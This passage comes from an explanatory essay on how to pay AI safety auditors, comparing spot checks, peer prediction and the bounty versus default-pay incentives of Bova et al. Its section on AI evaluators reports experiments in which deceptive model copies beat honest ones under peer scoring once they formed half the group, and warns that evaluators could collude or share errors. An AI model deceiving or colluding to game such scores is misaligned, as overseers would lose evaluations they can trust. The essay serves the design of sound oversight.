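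The same thing could happen in an audit. Suppose half of the 400 checks mention a chatbot, which has nothing to do with whether they hide a problem. If A and B both flag exactly those checks, their answers always match on the same check and match half the time across different checks. Each firm earns 0.5, more than three times what honest work would earn. The correction doesn't help because the firms' answers vary from check to check and match each other, just as honest answers would.

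To see why adding peer pay can increase the amount of checking needed, suppose the insurer scores a verified check in the same way but with the correct answer in place of B's verdict. A's honest work then scores 0.2625 on average, and flagging the chatbot checks scores zero. At $20,000 per point, working earns A $5,250 per verified check. If unverified checks earn a flat fee, A will work as long as

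q × $5,250 ≥ $800,

so the insurer needs to verify about 15% of the checks. What B does makes no difference.

If unverified checks earn peer pay at the same rate, each firm earns $10,000 per unverified check when the two flag the chatbot checks together, compared with $3,150 for honest work. Firm A would prefer both firms to work honestly only if the insurer verified more than 63% of the checks.

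Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their conditions, which cover all the suitable peer-prediction methods they knew of, spot checks with flat pay never need more checking than spot checks combined with peer prediction. Spot checks with flat pay also give a stronger guarantee, because honest work is the best choice whatever anyone else does. A peer grading system along these lines had worked well in a large class over three years. In some experiments with peer prediction, participants reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

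The proof depends on several assumptions:

- People either make full effort or none.
- Everyone can see the same irrelevant feature at no cost.
- Verified answers may be noisy but are unbiased.
- The organiser wants to minimise checking and doesn't care how much it pays out, as when the rewards are grades or points.
- Honest work has to be the best-paid equilibrium, so it isn't enough that honest firms have no reason to deviate.

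Xu and colleagues dispute the conclusion by changing some of its assumptions. In their model, effort varies continuously, payments can't be negative, and the organiser wants to spend as little as possible. They measure a peer-prediction method by the share of answers an organiser would have to check to motivate people equally well. They cite simulations in which some methods were competitive with checking 20% of tasks when people were already working fairly hard. But they also assume that people truthfully report what they observe, which leaves out the coordination that worried Gao and colleagues.

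The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the people being paid will coordinate. It may be reasonable to assume that thousands of anonymous crowd workers won't. That assumption is less safe for a handful of auditing firms that know one another. They could coordinate without conspiring if they all ran the same cheap public test suite and reported its results.

Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checking very wasteful at the scale needed for crowdsourcing, but the insurer has only 400 checks and needs to verify some of them anyway to detect shared errors. I would base pay on verified checks and use disagreement between firms only to decide where to look.

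Gao and colleagues describe an attractive compromise in which trusted graders check only a top layer of students, while peer prediction motivates those below. The insurer could pay A based on verified checks and pay B and C for their corrected agreement with A. B and C would then earn nothing extra from the tool they share, because A doesn't use it, but the problem would return if A bought it too.

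### Tests on AI evaluators

Recent experiments have tried peer prediction on language models, where researchers can compare the scores with known answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small "expert" model predict one model's answer, first unaided and then after reading another model's answer. They rewarded that other model according to how much its answer improved the prediction. The experiments used about 37,000 questions and models that are now old.

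With four copies of the same model, a deceptive minority scored worse than the honest models. In one set-up, the deceptive copies scored better when they made up at least half of the group. With a smaller expert, the scores were more resistant to this and became less clear only when three of the four copies were deceptive. The correlation between peer scores and true accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An insurer would need to know which of these subjects an audit resembles before paying anyone based on such scores.

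Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked an AI model whether two answers seemed to come from the same source, rather than which was better. They tested this on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. The score is the rate of correct "same" judgments plus the rate of correct "different" judgments, minus 1, which is the same formula as J.

Robertson and Koyejo measured how often each method scored two faithful answers above a pair with one faithful and one problematic answer, where guessing would score 0.5. The new method averaged 0.73, and an AI judge with access to the source averaged 0.66. On reviews of scientific papers, probably the task most like judging a developer's safety evidence, the new method scored only 0.54. Robertson and Koyejo warn that it can fail if participants add the same unhelpful content to their answers, and they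 didn't test participants who deliberately optimised for this. Auditors who use the same tool could add such content unintentionally.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses agreement in training. AI evaluators receive rewards for agreeing with one another, and the model they evaluate learns to match their majority judgment. If the evaluators shared as many errors as Apple's nine judges, the model could learn those errors.

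Robertson replaces the second evaluator with repeated runs of the first. The method compares how soon the evaluator's answer recurs on the same task with how soon it recurs on fresh tasks. This is practical for an AI evaluator that keeps no memory between runs, but an auditing firm's staff would remember their earlier verdict. The method also measures how much an answer reveals about the task rather than whether the answer is right. An evaluator that always flagged the chatbot checks would score well even if those flags were wrong.

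### Paying by default and penalising misses

In the insurer's comparison, several firms run the same checks. But a government that funds auditors across a whole market may see only the problems they catch and what later goes wrong. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that can't tell good auditors from weak ones and has to choose how to pay them.

An adversarial incentive pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A vigilant incentive pays every auditor by default, but takes the money back from any auditor found to have let an unsafe company through.

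In their main example, being a good auditor costs 1 unit more than being a weak one. Good auditors detect an unsafe company 60% of the time and weak ones never do. The payment is 1.2 units. Companies can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a good auditor. The auditors' earnings are then:

| Companies' behaviour | Good auditor, bounty | Weak auditor, bounty | Good auditor, paid by default | Weak auditor, paid by default |
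|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Most of the result comes from the last row. A good auditor deters these companies, so it catches none of them and never earns the bounty. With default pay, it keeps the payment because nothing went wrong, while a weak auditor loses it. A bounty above 1.67 units would make good auditing profitable while every company was unsafe, but only until the companies responded by behaving well under good auditors.

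Bova et al. then let these choices evolve among 50 auditors and 50 companies. Occasionally, an auditor or company compares its earnings with a peer's and is more likely to copy the peer if the peer earns much more. Very rarely, one tries a different strategy at random. Bova et al. use the probabilities of moving between strategies to calculate how much time the market spends in each state in the long run.

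They are most interested in cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition makes them unsafe. In one case, an unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast, with a 60% risk of disaster. Under the bounty, auditors that invest in quality soon have no unsafe companies to catch, so they stop investing and companies become unsafe again. In the long run no auditor is good. Under default pay, many auditors are good, though not all. If companies come to behave safely whoever audits them, a weak auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors invest less in quality until companies become unsafe again.

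Mixing the two can also fail. Bounties destabilised the whole system when they made up 20% of the incentives, and did less harm at 10%. Bova et al. also note that a reputation system could act as a bounty if it gave auditors high ratings for catching unsafe companies. This is a good reason to rank firms by the share of real problems they find rather than the number. Planted problems also help, because they give a good firm something to find even at a careful developer.

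The insurer could adapt default pay by deducting money for each verified problem that a firm missed. It would also have to penalise false alarms, which the model leaves out, because otherwise a firm could avoid all deductions by flagging everything. If the deductions matched the insurer's own costs of 10 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, B would lose 0.825 units per verified check on average, and could reduce this to 0.75 by flagging everything without looking.

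If firms lose 3 units for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, A would lose an average of 0.225 units per check, B 0.30 and C 0.375. A firm that flagged everything or nothing would lose 0.75. This ratio works best because there are three sound checks for every real problem. The insurer can still use its own costs in the ranking.

The default fee also has to cover the deductions that even a good firm will incur, or good firms may not take part. Bova et al. acknowledge that auditing would be an unappealing business if one missed problem could cost an auditor its income.

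### What the model assumes about developers

The model assumes that developers can see how good an auditor is before they decide how safe to be. Real developers mostly can't at present, but a credible ranking would help them. The model also assumes that audits are compulsory and that companies are assigned auditors rather than choosing them. If developers could use the ranking to pick a weak auditor, the deterrent would largely disappear. The model doesn't include collusion.

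With 10 developers instead of 50, default pay still reduced risk, but less effectively, because the developers' behaviour was more erratic. The White House accord has only six developers. The government also still needs to monitor incidents itself so that it can discover what auditors missed.

Most importantly, in the model, being unsafe is a choice that a company can reverse as soon as a good auditor appears. This fits a developer that skips a test to save time. It fits less well when a safeguard has a flaw the developer doesn't know about, because the developer can't remove the flaw by deciding to be safe. A good auditor will still find something in that case, so paying for discoveries is less likely to fail.

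Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, work well under these conditions. Bova et al. note that companies offer them voluntarily and generally aren't punished for the flaws found. A developer could therefore offer a separate bounty for flaws outside the fixed list of checks. But if a regulator punished developers for the reported flaws, the bounty would begin to resemble the one that failed in the model.
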